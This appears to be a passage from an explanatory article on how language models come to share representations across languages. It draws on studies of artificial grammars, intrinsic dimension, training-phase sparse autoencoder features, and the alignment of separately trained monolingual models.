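| 3 | ↑3 | ↑1, ↑2, ↑3 | 0.67 |
| 4 | ↓3 | ↓3, ↑1, ↑2, ½ ↑3 | 0.69 |
| 5 | ↓2 | ↓2, ↑1, ½ ↑2, ¼ ↑3 | 0.57 |
| 6 | ↓1 | ↓1, ½ ↑1, ¼ ↑2, ⅛ ↑3 | 0.06 |
| 7 | Next token | Mostly the next token | Under 0.02 |

Translations should therefore be most similar around step 4. They don't match perfectly even there, because the model still needs the language-specific belief ↑1 to choose the next token.

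Doshi and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on 16-token sentences from languages of this kind. Translations had the most similar neighbourhoods in the middle layers, and the similarity was greater when the languages shared more levels, much as the theory predicts. Many processes could produce a peak in the middle, so a second test is more informative. The researchers used a linear map to predict the theory's beliefs from the transformer's hidden states, and each belief was easiest to predict at roughly the expected layers. Deeper transformers spread the same steps over all their layers, which stretched the profile without changing its shape.

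### Removing what the previous layer predicts

On the way up, a hidden state contains one new, more abstract belief and several older ones about surface form. Since the older beliefs were already present one layer earlier, subtracting whatever is predictable from that layer should leave mostly the new belief. Doshi and colleagues call the remainder the layer's novelty:

r(ℓ) = h(ℓ) − [W h(ℓ−1) + b]

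They fit the matrix W and the vector b on many tokens so that the prediction in brackets is as close to h(ℓ) as possible. If the theory is right, r(ℓ) should be more similar between translations than h(ℓ), at least in the first half of the network. In the later layers of the transformers trained on artificial languages, r(ℓ) was less similar than h(ℓ), because the subtraction also removes shared beliefs that the state carries forward.

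They then tested the prediction on Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, using English sentences from the European Parliament and their Romanian and Polish translations. Novelty had a lower Information Imbalance than the full hidden states at most layers. Subtracting h(ℓ−1) directly, without fitting a prediction, improved similarity less consistently.

This result is good support for the theory, since the theory had not been fitted to these models. But any explanation in which the middle layers add shared content to leftover surface information would predict the same result. The test therefore doesn't show that language models process text by moving up and down a grammatical tree.

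### Mixed-language text and common directions

The theory also distinguishes similar neighbourhoods from coordinate alignment, where a probe trained on one language works on the other. The researchers created mixed sentences by swapping each language-specific branch for its counterpart in the other language with probability ε. When ε was 0, so no sentences were mixed, probes did not transfer well however much data the researchers added.

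With mixing, probes began to transfer once the number of training sentences P was large enough, and the necessary P grew as 1/ε. For example, if a million sentences were enough at a mixing rate of 10%, a rate of 1% would require ten million. This is because only about εP training examples contain both languages. Without such examples, training does not penalise the network for encoding the same upper symbol along different directions in each language.

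A study of real languages seems to contradict this. In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, Leino and Tiedemann (2026) trained four 1.4-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens of English and Finnish. Sentences paired with their translations made up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the text, depending on the model. All four models developed similar representations in the middle layers, and the amount of paired text made almost no difference by the end of training.

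Their main similarity score ignores linear transformations, so, like CKA, it can't detect coordinate alignment. A steering test is more relevant. The researchers added a "Finnish" vector to the hidden states while the models continued English stories, then had another language model rate the coherence of the Finnish continuations from 1 to 4. The model without paired text scored 2.32 with steering and 2.90 when given the story in Finnish. The model with 5% paired text scored 2.46 and 3.03, a nearly identical gap. Both models could use content from English text to write Finnish, which suggests that the two languages share some directions even without paired text.

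This is consistent with the theory if the web text contained enough mixed language. Leino and Tiedemann acknowledge that their filters may have missed some, and in 200 billion tokens even a very small proportion could exceed the threshold. English and Finnish also share names and numerals, whereas the artificial languages share no tokens. The threshold would also explain why, during the first 20,000 of about 95,000 training steps, the gap in coherence was smallest in the model with the most paired text and largest in the one with none. A model with more paired text would reach the threshold sooner, and its advantage would disappear once the others caught up.

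Paired translations may also be a weaker signal than sentences that switch language partway through. In *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 100 million words of English, Dutch and Chinese, with and without such switching. Switching made the representations of translations more similar, especially across scripts, and the effect lasted through later training on single-language documents.

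*The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that translation performance depended heavily on bilingual documents, although they made up less than 2% of the data. Other tasks involving several languages were largely unaffected. Translation also requires a model to recognise that it should switch languages, so a drop in translation quality doesn't prove that the shared representations are worse.

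### When the peak moves towards the output

A shared upper grammar alone does not guarantee a middle peak. If every tree has the same shape, which earlier symbols matter for the next token is fixed in advance. A network can then combine all the upward beliefs in one final step, which reduces the total from 2L − 1 steps to L + 1, or from seven to five when L = 4. In this solution, which Doshi and colleagues call encoder-only, similarity peaks at the penultimate layer.

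Transformers trained without mixed sentences behaved this way. With enough mixing and data, the peak moved to the middle, at roughly the same point as probes began to transfer. This is probably because a network reading mixed sentences must determine which language's rules apply to each branch, which favours a gradual descent.

The trees of natural sentences vary in shape. When the researchers let each symbol expand into either two or three others, so that the network had to infer the tree's shape, similarity again peaked in the middle layers. They take this as a reason to expect the full descent in natural language.

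On this account, where the peak falls depends on how much processing it takes to turn shared content into an output. A network that doesn't have to produce words or pixels may never need to move away from the shared representation, which would fit the late convergence in DINOv2. Doshi and colleagues have not yet extended the theory to such networks.

The meeting point also depends on how much processing the input needs. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) compared models whose tokenizers had the same vocabulary size but divided it among either 5 or 419 languages. With 5 languages, each language had more tokens of its own, and the representations of translations were much more similar in layers 0 to 8 than with 419. In layers 9 to 15, similarity was high with both tokenizers. This is probably because the 419-language tokenizer splits words into more pieces, which the early layers first have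 to join. In these models, however, similarity kept rising towards the later layers and dropped only at the last one, so it did not peak in the middle.

The theory also simplifies real language in other ways. Its two artificial languages have identical upper trees, with the branches in the same order, and a sharp boundary between shared and language-specific levels. Real translations often reorder phrases, and languages differ in which distinctions they make. In the theory, when one language has less training data, its lowest Information Imbalance with the other falls as roughly the 0.5 power of its share of the data, but for real languages, Acevedo and colleagues' comparison with the amount of text online suggests a power of about 0.2.

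### The rise in intrinsic dimension

*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) studied the middle layers by measuring intrinsic dimension instead of comparing translations. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe a set of points locally. A curled sheet of paper, for example, occupies three-dimensional space but has an intrinsic dimension of 2.

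We can estimate this number from distances between neighbours. In d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows as rᵈ, so

d ≈ ln 2 / ln(r₂ₖ / rₖ)

where rₖ is the distance from a point to its k-th nearest neighbour. If the 20th neighbour is 1.41 times as far away as the 10th, d is about 2. If it is only 1.07 times as far, d is about 10. Cheng and colleagues used a statistical version of this estimate and checked that it stayed stable for different values of k.

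Researchers estimated the intrinsic dimension of hidden states at the last token of 20-token passages in five models, each with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. The intrinsic dimension was in the tens. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OLMo 7B, it began to rise at about layer 6 or 7, and the peak was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT 6.7B, the peak came later, from about layer 17 to layer 23. Shuffling the tokens removed the peak, and untrained models had none, so the peak seems to reflect learned processing of coherent text.

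Probe results link the peak in dimension to abstraction. At the peak, probes became less accurate at identifying a sentence's length and the particular words in it, while their accuracy on grammar and meaning, such as detecting swapped words or an out-of-place noun or verb, was at or near its highest. In OPT, the peak and both changes came later, which makes a coincidence less likely. The evidence is only correlational, because the researchers did not change the dimension to see whether processing suffered.

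The process Doshi and colleagues propose could produce a similar rise, since the hidden state contains the most separate beliefs around steps 3 and 4. However, the depths don't match closely. The dimension peaked at relative depths of about 0.2 to 0.6 in four of the five models, while translations in DeepSeek-V3 were most similar at about 0.6 to 0.9. The dimension may rise while a model works out the meaning, and later layers may keep the result after the dimension has fallen. But the two measurements came from different models, and one used the last token while the other averaged over tokens.

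An earlier study by Valeriani and colleagues, mainly of image and protein transformers, found that meaning emerged as the dimension fell after an early peak. Cheng and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement with their own results to the earlier study's use of averaged tokens and a nearest-neighbour classifier, so the choice of token may matter a great deal. A high dimension alone is therefore not a reliable sign of shared meaning.

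### When sharing appears during training

Networks learn the rules of these artificial grammars from the bottom up. The theory therefore predicts that a model first learns each language separately, and that its representations of translations become similar only when it learns the levels that the languages share.

Inaba, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual*, found this order in models trained mainly on English and Japanese. They trained sparse autoencoders on checkpoints of five models with 150 million to 3.7 billion parameters. At layer 14 of the largest, the features went through three phases:

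| Training tokens | Typical features |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.4 billion | Respond to both languages, without a consistent meaning |
| 0.4 to 4 billion | Respond to related words in one language, such as "give", "gave" and "given" |
| Over 4 billion | Increasingly respond to related words in both, such as "assign" and 割り当て |

The shared features developed mostly in the middle layers. They began to appear after only about 0.2% of training, so a study with widely spaced checkpoints could miss the separate phase. This may be why Körner and colleagues describe shared concepts in EuroLLM as arising early. Körner and colleagues also found that how well a language fits the shared space depends on its proportion of the training data. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026), which used checkpoints taken every 185 million tokens from a model with 1.7 billion parameters, likewise found two main phases in learning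 to translate words.

To test whether shared features matter, Inaba and colleagues added features from the finished model to a checkpoint at 40 billion tokens. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Bilingual features lowered it from 22.43 to 21.96, Japanese features to 22.17 and English features to 22.28. All three sets helped, as we would expect when a weaker model receives information from a stronger one, but the bilingual set helped most in both languages.

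Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, traced neurons instead of features in BLOOM-560M, which has 24 layers. For 200 concepts, such as "earthquake", they found the neurons whose activity best predicted whether a sentence contained the concept. Early in training, these neurons differed between languages. Later, the overlap between languages grew most in layers 10 to 17.

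The researchers also activated the "earthquake" neurons they had found with Spanish text and had the model write from an empty prompt. After 10,000 training steps, the model wrote about earthquakes in Spanish, but after 400,000 it wrote about them mostly in English. By then, the neurons represented the concept without requiring Spanish. The model may have used English simply because that was its default language when the prompt was empty.

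Riemenschneider and Frank explain sharing as compression, in which limited capacity forces a model to reuse neurons for several languages. This fits the order of events, but it also suggests that smaller models should share more. Inaba and colleagues instead found that their larger models developed more bilingual features. Capacity may still matter, because a very small model may fail to learn the abstract content it could share.

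Model size seems to affect how strongly representations are shared more than the relative depth at which sharing occurs. Inaba and colleagues found bilingual features mainly in the middle layers at every size, though only weakly in the smallest model. Riemenschneider and Frank saw the same trends in the larger BLOOM-7B1. Sharing may shift slightly towards earlier layers as models improve. Acevedo and colleagues found that the larger Llama 3 models they tested matched translations slightly earlier, and Cheng and colleagues found that models which predicted text better had earlier dimension peaks (a rank correlation of 0.65 between prediction error and the start of the peak). That correlation comes from only five models on three collections of text.

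### Models that learned only one language

Compression can't explain similarity between models that never shared any neurons. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared models that were each trained on one language, using separate text. Across 36 language pairs, the average similarity (CKA) at the last layer was 0.78 for translations and 0.17 for shuffled sentences. Similarity increased with the amount of training data and was greater for languages with similar grammar.

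The researchers then used translated sentences to fit a single rotation from the English model's hidden states to the German model's. They inserted the rotated English states into the German model as it completed facts about capital cities. In most cases, this raised the probability the German model gave to the English model's answer. They counted any increase as a success, which is a lower standard than making that answer the top prediction. Even so, the German model could use states from a model that had learned no German.

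In these results, learning from text about the same world was enough to give separate models similar neighbourhoods, but not common directions. The researchers had to align the models' coordinates by using translations to fit a rotation.

It is less clear whether separate models agree most in the middle. Doshi and colleagues found a middle peak when they trained separate transformers on their two artificial languages. In *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) found a somewhat later peak in English, French and Chinese versions of BERT, an encoder that learns by filling in missing words. They fitted rotations between the models on half the sentences of *The Little Prince* and tested them on the rest. The correlation between the models rose from 0.054 at the first layer to 0.154 in the late-middle layers, then fell to 0.116 at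 the last.

Zhou and colleagues, however, found that CKA stayed nearly constant across layers. Their models predict the next word, so under the theory they should be more likely than BERT to become language-specific near the output. The choice of measure may explain the result, because CKA could stay high while the nearest neighbours change. Applying Information Imbalance to the same models would test this.
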